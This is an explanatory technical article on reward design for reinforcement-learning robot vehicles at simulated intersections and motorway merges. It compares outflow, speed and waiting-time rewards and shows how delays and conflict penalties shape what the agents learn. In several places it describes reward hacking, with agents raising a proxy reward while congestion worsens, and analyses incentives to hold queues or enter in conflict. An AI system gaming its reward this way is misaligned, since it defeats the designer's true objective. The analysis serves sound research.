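# Reward design for learning vehicles at intersections and merges, and how speed and throughput rewards can miss congestion

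## How vehicles at a junction are trained, and how congestion is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase its total future reward. Researchers have used this method to train simulated self-driving vehicles to regulate traffic where roads cross or merge. A vehicle that stops at the right moment holds back everyone behind it, so a modest number of these vehicles among human drivers can control traffic as a traffic light would. How well they do this depends heavily on the reward. Two natural choices are the number of vehicles that get through and the average speed of the traffic. Both can miss congestion, because the count can stay high for a while after a jam has formed and the average speed can leave out the vehicles that are stuck.

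In this field, a robot vehicle is one whose decisions come from the learned policy, the rule that training produces. All other vehicles count as human-driven, although in the experiments a set of equations simulates the human driver. The penetration rate is the share of robot vehicles in all traffic.

### A junction and how it locks up

At an ordinary four-way junction, traffic arrives from four directions, and each driver goes straight on or turns left or right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, modelled real intersections in Colorado Springs and left out right turns, since American drivers turning right usually don't have to wait for a green light. That leaves eight streams of traffic, one going straight and one turning left from each direction. Two streams conflict when their paths cross or merge, so they cannot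 both use the junction at once. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 conflict and eight are safe together: opposite streams going straight, opposite streams turning left, and the straight and left-turning streams from the same direction.

Four cars can block a junction completely, which is called gridlock. Suppose traffic drives on the right and one car from each direction has entered the junction, each occupying a quarter of it. The eastbound car waits for the northbound car to move, the northbound for the westbound, the westbound for the southbound, and the southbound for the eastbound, so none can clear the junction. Queues then grow on every approach, and a queue that reaches the previous junction can block that one too.

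An intersection can become congested without heavy traffic. When Wang and colleagues switched off the signals at one of their simulated intersections, with no robot vehicles present, gridlock formed within 15 minutes. Under these conditions, the intersection became congested at 200 vehicles an hour, compared with a real demand of about 700. They defined congestion as an average speed below 1 metre per second, but did not include speed in the reward.

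### One vehicle choosing Stop or Go

In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a learned policy controls each robot vehicle in the control zone, the last 30 metres before the junction. Once a second, a neural network receives 97 numbers: the vehicle's distance from the junction, the queue length and average waiting time of each of the eight streams, and whether each of ten segments along each stream's path through the junction is free or occupied. The network then chooses one of two actions, Go or Stop. Go applies full acceleration, while Stop brakes just hard enough to halt the vehicle at the entrance, which takes about 1.7 metres per second squared for a car that enters the zone at 10 metres per second. An emergency brake overrides both actions.

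After each decision the simulator computes a reward. Training aims at the discounted sum of all the rewards to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts. Wang and colleagues used 0.99. At one decision a second, a reward one minute away then keeps 55% of its weight, and a reward five minutes away keeps 5%. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, used the same factor with half-second steps, so in their set-up a reward one minute away keeps only 30%. The discount factor looks like a technical detail, but it decides how far ahead a jam can lie and still matter to the vehicle that causes it.

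Training proceeds in episodes, which are simulation runs with a beginning and an end. Yan and Wu's episodes lasted 2,000 steps, or roughly 17 minutes. In *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, Laval and Zhou (2020) find the use of episodes puzzling in the related field of traffic-signal control, because traffic has no natural end point. They point out that even an empty network is not an end point, since it empties because demand falls, not because of good control decisions.

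Yan and Wu's method runs many episodes, then adjusts the network to make each action more or less probable according to the discounted rewards that followed it. The algorithm in the Colorado experiments separately estimates the discounted sum of rewards for Stop and for Go, and corrects each estimate against the reward received plus the estimate for the next moment. Neither method is given a list of correct decisions. If a car enters at second 10 and the junction locks at second 40, training can discourage the entry only if the reward drops soon enough for the algorithm to connect the drop with the entry.

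### Many vehicles, one policy

The number of possible joint decisions grows exponentially with the number of robot vehicles. Yan and Wu gave each vehicle three options (accelerate, hold speed, brake), and their busiest settings had around 30 vehicles in the road network at a time. If all 30 were robot vehicles, there would be 3³⁰ combinations, about 200 trillion, every half-second. Yan and Wu therefore have each vehicle decide from its own local observation, using a policy network shared by all the vehicles. Each vehicle's experience helps train this shared policy, which still works when the number of vehicles changes. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes vehicles that share one policy and decide independently.

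The broader pattern is called centralized training with decentralized execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places it between methods where a central controller also makes the decisions after training and methods where agents also train separately. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it as the dominant approach, though it needs central infrastructure during training. In the textbook version, set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent i draws its action from a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) that depends only on its own observation oᵢ. During training, a second network, the critic, can use the complete state s and every agent's action to estimate the value Q(s, a₁, …, a_N). Engineers discard the critic after training.

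Training in the Colorado system is centralized in a looser sense. Its value network takes in only what a single vehicle observes, so the centralized part is mainly pooled experience and a reward that the simulator computes from its full record. On the road, a robot vehicle gets its information about queues and waiting times from the broadcasts of other robot vehicles, and it underestimates both when most of the traffic is human-driven. The designer can still base the reward on the waiting times of all vehicles, because the reward is needed only during training.

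### What the simulator supplies

Most of the work on robot vehicles at junctions uses SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a program that moves every vehicle individually, step by step. A car-following model decides how each human-driven vehicle reacts to the one ahead. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* describes the general scheme: at every step the model computes a safe speed from the vehicle in front and from the right-of-way rules. Yan and Wu, like Wang and colleagues, used the Intelligent Driver Model for their human drivers. Its inputs, as *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains, are the driver's own speed v, the gap s to the next vehicle and the difference in speed between the two. Its output is an acceleration:

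a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the vehicle's maximum acceleration, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, and s* is the driver's desired gap, which grows with speed and with the rate of closing in. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates to v₀. Behind a robot vehicle that has stopped at the entrance, the actual gap s shrinks, the last term dominates, and the follower stops a couple of metres short. Robot vehicles control human drivers only through this braking response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when there are few robot vehicles, human drivers can avoid this control by changing lanes and going round them.

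Some of the simulator's conventions affect how a jam appears in the data. By default, SUMO treats a vehicle stuck at the head of a queue for more than 300 seconds as gridlocked, removes it and puts it back further along its route, a step known in the manual as teleporting. Unless the experimenter turns this off, teleporting clears some of the gridlock that the experiment is meant to study. The data also depend on how vehicles with no room to enter the network are handled. SUMO can record their delay, but Yan and Wu dropped them from the simulation.

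### Measures of congestion

Traffic engineers debated these measures long before anyone used them as rewards. *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI*, a manual from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes the common measures and their weaknesses. The table gives working definitions, and its last column shows how each measure behaves when traffic has stopped completely.

| Measure | Definition | In a complete standstill |
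|---|---|---|
| Density | Vehicles per length of road | Sits at its maximum |
| Flow | Vehicles passing a point per unit of time; outflow is the number leaving the network in one time step | Zero |
| Average speed | Mean speed, at one instant, of the vehicles counted as present | Zero |
| Queue length | Number of vehicles waiting on the approaches | Grows until the counted stretch of road is full |
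| Waiting time | How long a vehicle has stood still without a break | Keeps rising |
| Total travel time | Time that all vehicles together spend on their trips | Keeps rising |
| Delay | Travel time minus the time the trip would take on a free road | Keeps rising |

Definitions of waiting time vary. SUMO treats a vehicle as waiting when its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. The counter behind the gridlock rule resets to zero when the vehicle moves faster than that, even if it only moves up one place in the queue. The waiting time in SUMO's *TripInfo* output instead adds up all the standing time of a trip. Wang and colleagues count only unbroken standing time inside the control zone. With SUMO's default 5-metre cars and 2.5-metre gaps, a 30-metre zone holds four stationary cars per lane, so a fifth car's wait is not counted until it moves into the zone.

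Three of the measures are related by flow = density × speed. This holds on average for steady traffic, with speed averaged over a stretch of road at one instant. A detector at a fixed point gives a slightly higher average speed because fast cars pass it more often. In an exercise for MIT students from *Traffic Flow Theory* (Wu, 2026), a motorway has a free speed of 60 miles per hour, carries at most 100 vehicles a minute, and comes to a standstill at 600 vehicles per mile. Everyone drives at full speed up to a density of 100 vehicles per mile. Beyond that, flow falls linearly to zero at 600 vehicles per mile.

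Suppose a detector counts 50 vehicles a minute, or 3,000 an hour. The road may be holding 50 vehicles per mile at 60 miles per hour, or 350 vehicles per mile at about 8.6 miles per hour, since flow is density times speed. Driving two miles takes 2 minutes in the first case and about 14 in the second, but a reward equal to the flow would be the same in both.

Speed has the advantage of distinguishing these two states, but on the same curve it stays constant between 0 and 100 vehicles per mile, so it does not show that the road is filling up. FHWA makes the same criticism of speed on real roads, where it changes little until traffic reaches capacity. FHWA adds that once all the vehicles have stopped, speed cannot show that congestion is getting worse. Of the measures it lists, only travel time and delay keep rising in what it calls "parking lot" conditions.

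### What the designer wants and what the agents maximise

Travel time makes a poor training reward, even though most designers ultimately want short journeys for everyone, without collisions. The average is known only at the end of a run, and *Back to Basics* (2021) calls rewards based on travel time "extremely sparse and delayed". SUMO records a trip's duration when the vehicle arrives and by default omits unfinished trips, so the result would exclude vehicles trapped in gridlock. Travel time also depends on things the controller cannot influence, such as how fast a driver goes on an open road, as *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) points out.

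Designers therefore use a proxy reward, a quantity they can measure at every step, and hope that it rises and falls with the true objective. One argument for queue length is that a car standing in a queue for one second adds one second to total travel time, so the queue lengths, summed over every second of a run, equal the time lost in queues. Engineers measure delay at real junctions this way. If they count 4, 8, 12 and 6 queued cars at intervals of 15 seconds, the delay is 30 × 15 = 450 vehicle-seconds, plus a correction for braking and pulling away. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning* offers a proof that optimising queue length is the same as optimising travel time, while *Back to Basics* claims only that the two are approximately proportional if changes of speed are neglected. The more cautious claim seems right, since a car moving at walking pace loses time without standing in a queue.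 Weighted mixtures of several measures are common but have no such guarantee.

A proxy reward must meet two demands. First, its maximum must lie at the behaviour the designer wants. If a reward only penalised collisions, a perfect learner would never enter the junction. Researchers call it reward hacking when agents raise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Second, the reward must respond soon enough for the algorithm to learn from it. Outflow is the standard example of a reward that responds too late. Cars that have already cleared the junction keep leaving the network after traffic has locked, and Wang and colleagues report that episodes often ended before the reward reflected the jam.

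Longer episodes, more data or a discount factor closer to 1 can help when the reward signal arrives late. They don't fix a reward whose optimal policy is bad, and better training may bring the agents closer to that policy. In practice the two faults can overlap, because if every episode ends before the consequences arrive, the policy that scores best within an episode may be a bad one.

A policy can also learn nothing from a reward that is prompt and correct in principle. Laval and Zhou studied grids of traffic lights and found that as the streets fill up, the average flow hardly depends on what the lights do. They argue that even a very bad policy sends more cars through a junction than the crowded road beyond can take. In an earlier version of the work, *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning* (2019), they rewarded each signal for the flow through its intersection, relative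 to what the network would normally carry at that density. Policies trained with more than 75% of the road space occupied performed very poorly in all traffic, even light traffic. Policies trained in free-flowing conditions did well at every density, and Laval and Zhou recommended leaving congested data out of training.

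## Rewarding departures: small grids and four Colorado intersections

Yan and Wu trained their vehicles with one of the simplest rewards available at a junction. At every half-second step, all the robot vehicles receive the same number:

outflow − 5 × collisions

Outflow is the number of vehicles that leave the network, and collisions is the number of crashes anywhere in it. One crash cancels out five departures. Throughput was the main aim and safety the second, though the two largely coincide because crashes also reduce outflow. Yan and Wu subtract the reward's running average and divide the result by a measure of how much the accumulated reward varies before passing it to the learning algorithm. This makes training steadier, but it also changes the reward for each step. A step with an ordinary number of departures receives roughly zero, and the reward becomes negative when no vehicles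 leave.

The reward worked well on the small road networks it was designed for. Two years later, another group tried the method on real intersections and criticized the reward for not reflecting gridlock.

### Near-optimal throughput on small grids

The small networks consist of single-lane streets on which every vehicle goes straight. Yan and Wu trained on a pair of junctions with traffic from two directions and, separately, on a single junction with traffic from all four. Each stretch of road is 100 metres long and has a speed limit of 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour). They used one policy for 16 traffic settings, in which between 400 and 1,000 vehicles an hour entered each lane, with separate rates for the horizontal and vertical streets.

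They left out combinations that were too heavy for any controller and those that were trivially light. There is good reason to leave out light traffic with a reward of this kind. When the roads are quiet, every vehicle gets through eventually, so over a long run outflow equals inflow under any policy that keeps the junction open, whether traffic moves smoothly or slowly.

Yan and Wu's benchmark was the best fixed signal plan for each setting, which they call the Oracle. A search program adjusted the green times for the two directions until it found the pair with the highest throughput. They also set the yellow and all-red times to zero, so the signals lost no time in changing. They expected robot vehicles to do no better than the Oracle, because a signal can act at any moment, while robot vehicles can hold traffic back only when one of them is near the junction.

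On the pair of junctions, the learned policies came close to the Oracle across the 16 settings. They did best when a third of the vehicles were robot vehicles. At 10%, even the busiest settings may have only about three robot vehicles on the road at a time, which is probably too few to control the junctions. At 100%, around 30 vehicles must coordinate, which Yan and Wu suspect is harder to learn. The four-way junction needed more robot vehicles, with 50% doing much better than 33%. Yan and Wu also moved policies from the pair of junctions to a grid of nine without further training. Performance fell somewhat, especially in heavy traffic, but the policies still did better than the baseline methods.

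The vehicles behaved much like a traffic signal, holding back one stream while a group from the other crossed, then switching. When 1,000 vehicles an hour were heading east and 700 north, the eastbound groups were larger. Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding terms that lead the learner towards a behaviour they have in mind. Yan and Wu used none, and their reward had no term for forming groups or alternating between the streams.

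Outflow was the reward, the criterion for choosing among saved versions of the policy, and the measure of success. The results therefore show that the vehicles learned to maximise outflow. High outflow doesn't guarantee short journeys for everyone, because each departure counts the same whether the driver waited ten seconds or ten minutes.

Yan and Wu considered total trip time, the other common measure, but rejected it because it can depend on the length of the simulation. When more vehicles arrive than a junction can serve, the queue may grow for as long as the simulation runs, and trip times grow with it. Outflow does not depend on the simulation's length, which is a sound reason to use it for comparing controllers. But according to the FHWA manual, the same growth makes travel time informative in a standstill, and a count of departures does not capture that growth. Outflow does account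 for the vehicles that Yan and Wu drop for lack of room to enter, which an average of trip times would omit, because they reduce the number of departures.

### The follow-up and the limits of size

In a 2022 follow-up, *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues kept throughput as the objective but switched to a learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in a single update. At a four-way junction with 33% robot vehicles, it clearly beat the 2021 method at every traffic density, even though the team had carefully tuned the older method's learning rate. So at least some of the earlier shortfall came from the older algorithm rather than the reward.

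The testing was also more demanding, because a policy could score well only by clearing an existing jam. The simulation first ran for up to 500 seconds with human-style driving, long enough for congestion to build up fully. The learned policy then took over, and Yan and colleagues measured the outflow only after traffic had settled into its new pattern. They also wrote a simple rule that imitated the signal-like behaviour, with green times tuned separately for each setting, but it performed worse than the learned policy.

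The same reward worked at two motorway merges. At a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one, human-style drivers took turns and slowed almost to a stop in heavy traffic, while robot vehicles learned to let whole groups through. At an on-ramp, the robot vehicles learned to hold back traffic upstream so that vehicles could merge faster. In each of these networks, the last point of conflict is at most 100 metres from the exit, so a blockage there reduces departures within seconds.

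Yan and Wu write that one shared count becomes difficult to optimise in large scenarios and that designers may have to split it into separate rewards. Every system in the 2022 work held fewer than 50 vehicles at a time. Yan and colleagues write that for much larger systems, the objective must be divisible into local parts, such as the throughput of each area, and the total number of decisions must stay manageable.

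### A replay of gridlock in Colorado

Wang and colleagues tested Yan and Wu's method at the four Colorado intersections, where it did poorly. Its waiting times at the busiest intersection were among the worst of all the methods compared. To explain why they had designed a different reward, Wang and colleagues recreated a gridlock by switching off the signals, filling the roads with human drivers only, and letting the intersection lock up. They computed the departure reward and their own reward, which uses waiting time and a penalty for conflicting decisions, to see how each changed as the jam formed. No vehicle was learning during this run.

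They again judged congestion by the average speed inside the intersection, which dropped rapidly to nearly zero, well below their threshold of 1 metre per second. Their own reward dropped with it, but the departure reward, which counts departures, did not fall in time. They used average speed only to measure congestion in this comparison and did not train any vehicle to maximise it.

Wang and colleagues also computed both rewards with 80% robot vehicles, a setting in which traffic kept moving. Their own reward was much higher than in the gridlock, but the departure reward was nearly the same in both cases. They attribute the departure reward's small change to the delay before a jam reduces outflow.

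### How long the count stays high

If the road from the junction to the edge of the network is L metres long and traffic on it moves at v metres per second, vehicles that cleared the junction just before it locked keep leaving for L ÷ v seconds, and the outflow stays the same during that time. With 500 metres of road and a speed of 13 metres per second, the delay is about 38 seconds. On Yan and Wu's grids, where the last stretch is 100 metres, it is about 8 seconds.

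The delay therefore depends on where the experimenter ends the network. SUMO's routing tool tends to end routes close to the intersection. Wang and colleagues moved the ends further out because very short routes make a simulation unrealistic, but this also lengthened the delay before the departure reward. On side roads, their vehicles leave at the next intersection downstream. On the main road, which connects all four intersections, they leave at its far end.

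Two other features of the Colorado simulation may have kept the count high. Right-turning vehicles mostly have their own lane and barely enter the intersection, so some could still leave during a gridlock. The four intersections also probably belong to a single simulated network, because vehicles on the main road can pass through all of them. If so, vehicles leaving from the other three would still add to the outflow while one was blocked, whereas the speed curve covers only the inside of one intersection.

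A penalty that arrives 38 seconds late still counts after discounting. With Colorado's discount factor of 0.99 per second, it keeps 0.99³⁸, or about 68%, of its weight. If the factor applied every half second, as in Yan and Wu's setup, it would keep 0.99⁷⁶, or about 47%. Their own exit roads delay the penalty by only 8 seconds, which leaves 85%.

An episode that ends early does more damage. Suppose one vehicle leaves every second in normal traffic until a lock permanently stops all departures. The table shows how many discounted departures are lost by the end of the episode, compared with normal traffic over the same period, at a discount factor of 0.99 per second.

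| Time from the lock to the end of the episode | Loss if the count drops at once | Loss if the count drops after 38 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 26 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 45 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 38 |
| 5 minutes | 95 | 63 |
| No end | 100 | 68 |

If the simulation keeps running, the delay removes about a third of the loss. If it stops within 38 seconds of the lock, the delay removes all of the loss, and the recorded departures are the same after an entry that causes a lock as after a harmless one. According to Wang and colleagues, episodes in Colorado often ended too early. In Yan and Wu's fixed episodes of 1,000 seconds, a 38-second delay would remove the whole loss only for locks that form in the last 4% of the episode.

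Ending a simulation early can also act as a penalty. A learner that gains a point for every departure loses all its future points when the simulation stops, if the algorithm treats the stop as final. Subtracting the average reward, as Yan and Wu do, largely cancels this penalty, because an ordinary second of traffic is then worth about zero, the same as a second that is never simulated. Whether an early end hides a jam or penalizes it therefore depends on the implementation, and early endings alone don't show that a departure reward is useless.

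Even in a long episode, the delay makes it hard to find the decision that caused the jam. Ten robot vehicles deciding once a second make 380 decisions in 38 seconds, and the drop in outflow follows all of these as well as the decision that locked the junction. Averaging over many episodes can separate that decision from the others, but it requires more data. Until the outflow drops, a vehicle that chooses Go in front of a junction that has just locked still receives the normal reward.

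Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, describe an extreme form of the problem. In one of their systems, each vehicle collects rewards only while it is on the simulated road. Its driving affects the outflow only after it has left, so an outflow reward would never reward it for its own actions. They chose a different reward for that system.

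### Weighing the replay

The delay is real, but the replay is weaker evidence of its effects than it appears, partly because it is unclear what the departure reward's curve plots. The count for a single second jumps between zero and a few vehicles, so a readable graph needs some smoothing or adding up. An earlier version of the Colorado work, *Learning to Control and Coordinate Hybrid Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), plots part of the team's own reward as a running total, but its caption leaves unclear whether the departure curve is one too. If it is, the curve could hardly have fallen, because it would drop only when collisions outnumbered departures. Gridlock would flatten the curve instead, and the fair comparison would be between slopes.

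The run with 80% robot vehicles also gives reason to doubt that delay is the only fault. If it were, the departure rewards for flowing and blocked traffic should diverge once the last vehicles have left the exit roads. That takes less than a minute on 500 metres of road, and the team's evaluation runs lasted 1,000 seconds, yet Wang and colleagues found very little difference. A short plotted period, a running total or a steady stream of vehicles from elsewhere in the network could explain this.

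The other reward in the comparison, from Wang and colleagues, has a waiting-time part that is negative when a robot vehicle chooses Stop and positive when it chooses Go. In a gridlock made up entirely of human drivers, no vehicle makes that choice, so the team had to assume an action to draw the curve. If they assumed Stop, the curve is just the negative of the waiting time, and it falls as soon as queues build. If they assumed Go, the waiting-time part rises during the same jam, and only the conflict penalty can pull the total down. Their description of the replay doesn't make clear which action they assumed.

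Besides, a reward that follows congestion closely in a replay may still train vehicles badly. The direct test would be to train the same vehicles twice, in the same traffic and with the same algorithm, and change only the reward. Wang and colleagues report no such test. Their vehicles differ from the ones running Yan and Wu's method in several other ways:

- They tested Yan and Wu's method only with 100% robot vehicles, although on the pair of junctions this share had done worse than a third.
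- They had to enlarge the input of Yan and Wu's network to fit intersections with up to 21 incoming lanes. The original handled single-lane roads without turns.
- The two methods use different learning algorithms and give the vehicles different actions to choose from.
- The Colorado vehicles also obey a fixed rule that refuses entry while a vehicle from a conflicting stream is inside the intersection. When several robot vehicles from conflicting streams want to enter at once, the rule admits only one.

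The last difference may be the most important, because a rule that keeps conflicting vehicles out of the intersection prevents many gridlocks whatever the reward is. The comparison also used the 2021 method, although the 2022 algorithm had already done better with the same objective. The delayed reward may still explain part of the poor results in Colorado, but the experiments can't show how much.

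### The same reward on a short and a long motorway

Motorway merges provide a closer test, because Cui and colleagues rewarded vehicles for departures in both a short network and a long one. In the short network, a ramp joins a single-lane motorway 100 metres before the exit, and one in ten vehicles on the main road is a robot vehicle. The number of vehicles leaving this network rose from 1,558 an hour with human drivers only to 1,804 with vehicles trained on departures.

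The long network copies the shape of a stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with 3.1 kilometres of main road before the merge and 5.1 kilometres after it. When Cui and colleagues trained vehicles from scratch there with the same reward, the outflow was 367 vehicles an hour, compared with 937 for human drivers. At the human drivers' average speed of about 16 metres per second, a vehicle needs more than five minutes to get from the merge to the exit and more than eight minutes to drive the whole main road, which is about half of the 1,000-second episode.

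Cui and colleagues name the delay as one of three causes. The others are the huge number of joint decisions, with as many as 30 robot vehicles under one central controller, and the noise in a reward that covers hundreds of vehicles, most of which the controller barely affects. The delay can be only part of the explanation, because a reward based mainly on speed, which doesn't depend on vehicles reaching the exit, also did worse than human drivers on the long road. It produced 638 departures an hour.

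Their remedy was to control robot vehicles only inside a window around the merge. Training from scratch within this window, again with a reward for departures, raised the outflow to 1,013 vehicles an hour, which is better than human driving. A policy carried over from the short network reached 1,017, but the difference was not statistically significant. The window reduces the number of vehicles to control and the noise as well as the delay, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay either. But it shows that a departure reward can work on a long motorway if training concentrates on where vehicles conflict.

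Judged by average speed across the network, the failed policy would have looked like an improvement. Its average was 19.6 metres per second, higher than the human drivers' 16.3, but only 562 vehicles an hour got onto the road instead of 2,185. The average did not include the vehicles left waiting outside.

Departure rewards are still used at bottlenecks. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), robot vehicles approaching a congested bridge receive a reward equal to the outflow over the last ten seconds. This window smooths out the jumps of a step-by-step count, but the reward reflects changes in outflow slightly later because each departure stays in the total for ten seconds.

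Designers can also count vehicles nearer to the conflict. In the 2023 version of the Colorado work, Wang and colleagues included in the reward a count of vehicles entering the intersection from each direction, along with queue length, waiting time and a heavy penalty for conflicts. A count at the entrance responds at once, but without the other terms it would also reward the entries that cause gridlock. Counting vehicles as they clear the far side would avoid this, because the count would stop rising within seconds of gridlock and sending more vehicles into the blocked junction would not raise it.

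## Rewarding waiting time and penalising conflicting decisions

Under the reward that Wang and colleagues chose for Colorado, each robot vehicle gains or loses according to how long its own stream has been waiting, and is penalised if its decision conflicts with another vehicle's movement. Both quantities change at the junction, so the reward responds within a second or so and doesn't depend on vehicles leaving the network. How to weigh the two parts against each other remains an open question. It is also hard to say how much the reward contributes, because a fixed rule can overrule the vehicles' decisions.

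### Learning from a single decision

Robot vehicles within 30 metres of the junction choose Stop or Go once a second, using the 97 numbers that describe their own position and the eight streams. Wang and colleagues trained them with Rainbow DQN, an algorithm that combines six extensions of an earlier one, the deep Q-network. A neural network with three layers of 512 units estimates the discounted future reward of each action. After every decision, training tries to reduce the squared error

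(r + γ · q̄(s′, a*) − q(s, a))²

Here q(s, a) is the network's estimate for the action taken, r is the reward received, and a* is the action with the network's highest estimate one second later. q̄ comes from an older copy of the network, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally so that the target doesn't change with every update. Suppose the estimate for Stop was −0.5, the reward is −0.2 and the best estimate one second later is −0.1. The target is then −0.2 + 0.99 × (−0.1), or about −0.3, and training moves the estimate up towards it.

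The algorithm stores the last 50,000 decisions and learns from them in batches of 32. With 20 robot vehicles near the junctions, new decisions would replace all the stored ones in about 42 minutes of simulated traffic. If traffic locks up at a junction during training, the memory soon fills with examples of vehicles standing in a jam, where neither action makes much difference.

For the traffic itself, Wang and colleagues used turning counts from the city of Colorado Springs, which record how many vehicles take each direction at an intersection. They trained the vehicles at four intersections, numbered I to IV, and kept two more for testing. A car on the main road can pass several intersections and appear in several counts, so they adjusted the number of routes until the simulated counts matched the real ones. They checked the match with a standard measure in traffic engineering, the GEH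 statistic:

√(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the simulated count and C the observed one. Engineers generally accept values below 5, and the averages at the six intersections ranged from 1.49 to 2.34. A simulated count of 440 against an observed 400 gives 1.95, so the volumes are close. Most of the experiments also depend on real drivers behaving like the simulated ones once the signals are off, which this statistic can't confirm.

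### Two versions of the reward

In the 2023 version of the Colorado work, the reward had a local term and a term for the whole intersection. The local term had three cases:

- For Go, the vehicle received (outflow + queue length) × waiting time, all measured for its own stream. Outflow here meant vehicles entering the intersection.
- For Stop, it received 0.
- For a conflicting decision, it received −100.

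The other term was the change in queue length × waiting time, summed over the streams.

The local term gives a larger reward for releasing a car from a longer queue. Suppose two streams have waited equally long, one with three cars in the queue and one with nine, and one car enters from either. The rewards are proportional to 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 9 = 10, so the reward for releasing a car from the longer queue is two and a half times as large. This weighting suits a designer who wants to save time for as many people as possible.

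But the local term doesn't penalise stopping, and its reward for going grows as the queue waits. If the queue has waited 20 seconds, holding it for another 20 doubles the reward. At a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a reward 20 seconds away keeps 82% of its value, so waiting is worth 1.64 times as much as going immediately, even if no more cars join the queue. A vehicle that maximised only the local term would therefore hold the queue to earn a larger reward for releasing it later. The term for the whole intersection presumably discourages this, since holding a queue increases the total waiting traffic, but how well it does so depends on the relative weights of the two terms.

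The 2024 version is simpler. If w is the average waiting time, in seconds, of the vehicles in the robot vehicle's own stream, the reward is

- w/200 for Go
- −w/200 for Stop
- a further −1 if the movement conflicts with other vehicles in the intersection.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why they changed the reward. The 200 only scales waiting times to between 0 and 1.

This version penalises a robot vehicle for every second it stops, and the penalty grows with the average wait in its stream. A vehicle at the head of a stream with an average wait of 40 seconds loses 0.2 by choosing Stop. If it stops for ten seconds while the average climbs from 40 to 49, it loses about 2.2 in total, and the Go that follows earns only 0.25. The vehicle therefore no longer gains by holding a queue to collect a larger reward.

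However, because w is an average, it does not reflect how many cars are waiting. A single left-turning car that has waited 90 seconds outweighs a dozen cars going straight that have waited an average of 30, although the dozen have lost 360 vehicle-seconds in total. This benefits drivers in streams with few cars, but the reward no longer closely tracks total delay, which traffic engineers usually want to reduce.

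### When a conflicting Go scores higher than Stop

The two parts of the 2024 reward can pull in opposite directions. Without a conflict, Go beats Stop by w/200 − (−w/200) = w/100. A conflict costs 1. In a single step, a conflicting Go therefore scores higher than Stop when

w/200 − 1 > −w/200, or w > 100 seconds.

At an average wait of 150 seconds, for instance, a conflicting Go earns −0.25 and Stop −0.75.

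Whether streams wait that long depends on how congested the junction is. At intersection I, the median of the average waits under the city's traffic signals was 46.5 seconds, which Wang and colleagues use as their reference for a congested direction. The threshold is more than twice that, so in ordinary traffic a vehicle that is certain to cause a conflict earns more reward by stopping. Once the junction has jammed and waits keep climbing, the penalty no longer deters the vehicle from entering, even though another car in the middle would do the most harm then.

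But a vehicle is rarely certain whether a car from a conflicting stream will choose Go in the same second. If the chance of a conflict is p, the expected reward for Go is w/200 − p, and Go is the better choice whenever p is below w/100. A vehicle maximising this reward would therefore accept a conflict risk of up to 10% after an average wait of 10 seconds, and up to 46.5% at the reference wait of 46.5 seconds, which is normal under the city's signals.

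The same formula shows how vehicles could learn to take turns. Suppose one stream has waited 10 seconds and a conflicting stream has waited 80. The vehicle from the first stream should go only if the other is more than 90% likely to stop, while the vehicle from the second should go unless the other is at least 80% likely to go. Each vehicle observes the waiting times of all eight streams, so it can learn during training which of the two usually yields. The longer-waiting stream tends to get priority, even though a vehicle's reward doesn't include the other stream's wait. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), a later variant, keeps the waiting term and adds separate terms for fairness and the risk of conflict.

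### The rule that overrides Go

In the Colorado system, vehicles can't act freely on these incentives, because the fixed rule blocks entry while a conflicting vehicle is inside the intersection. If several robot vehicles from conflicting streams reach the entrance and all choose Go, the system admits only the one with the highest priority score. Each vehicle's score is the average of its waiting time and queue length, so queue length affects which vehicle enters even though the 2024 reward leaves it out.

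A car standing at the entrance is in the same situation one second later whether it chooses Stop or has its Go refused, because it doesn't move either way. The choice affects only the reward for that second, so the 100-second threshold holds however far ahead the vehicle looks. This assumes the simulator rewards the vehicle's own choice, not the corrected one. Above the threshold, the best policy is to choose Go every second and let the rule hold the car back.

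Without the rule, the car would enter, and the threshold would usually be lower. If the conflicting traffic will clear in five seconds, the car can enter now for w/200 − 1, or it can be penalised for five seconds of stopping and then enter freely. With the discount factor of 0.99, entering at once scores higher once the average wait passes about 40 seconds. If the conflicting traffic needs ten seconds to clear, the threshold falls to about 17 seconds. This assumes that a vehicle's rewards end when it enters the junction, as they plausibly do when the policy acts only on the approach. In that case, a car that locks the junction receives only the single penalty of 1, and the effects of the jam fall on the vehicles behind it.

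Wang and colleagues tested the rule with an ablation, training the vehicles with and without it. They used three common algorithms, Rainbow DQN, PPO and SAC. With the rule, Rainbow DQN and PPO gave similar results and SAC did slightly worse. Without it, none of the algorithms learned to control the traffic.

Their explanation is that conflicts during training cause congestion, which spoils the data the vehicles learn from. This seems plausible because a jam can quickly fill the algorithm's memory. The low thresholds without the rule suggest another explanation, that the reward itself favours too many conflicting entries. The ablation can't separate the two, but one could do so by keeping the rule during training and switching it off afterwards, or by training without it but with a much heavier penalty.

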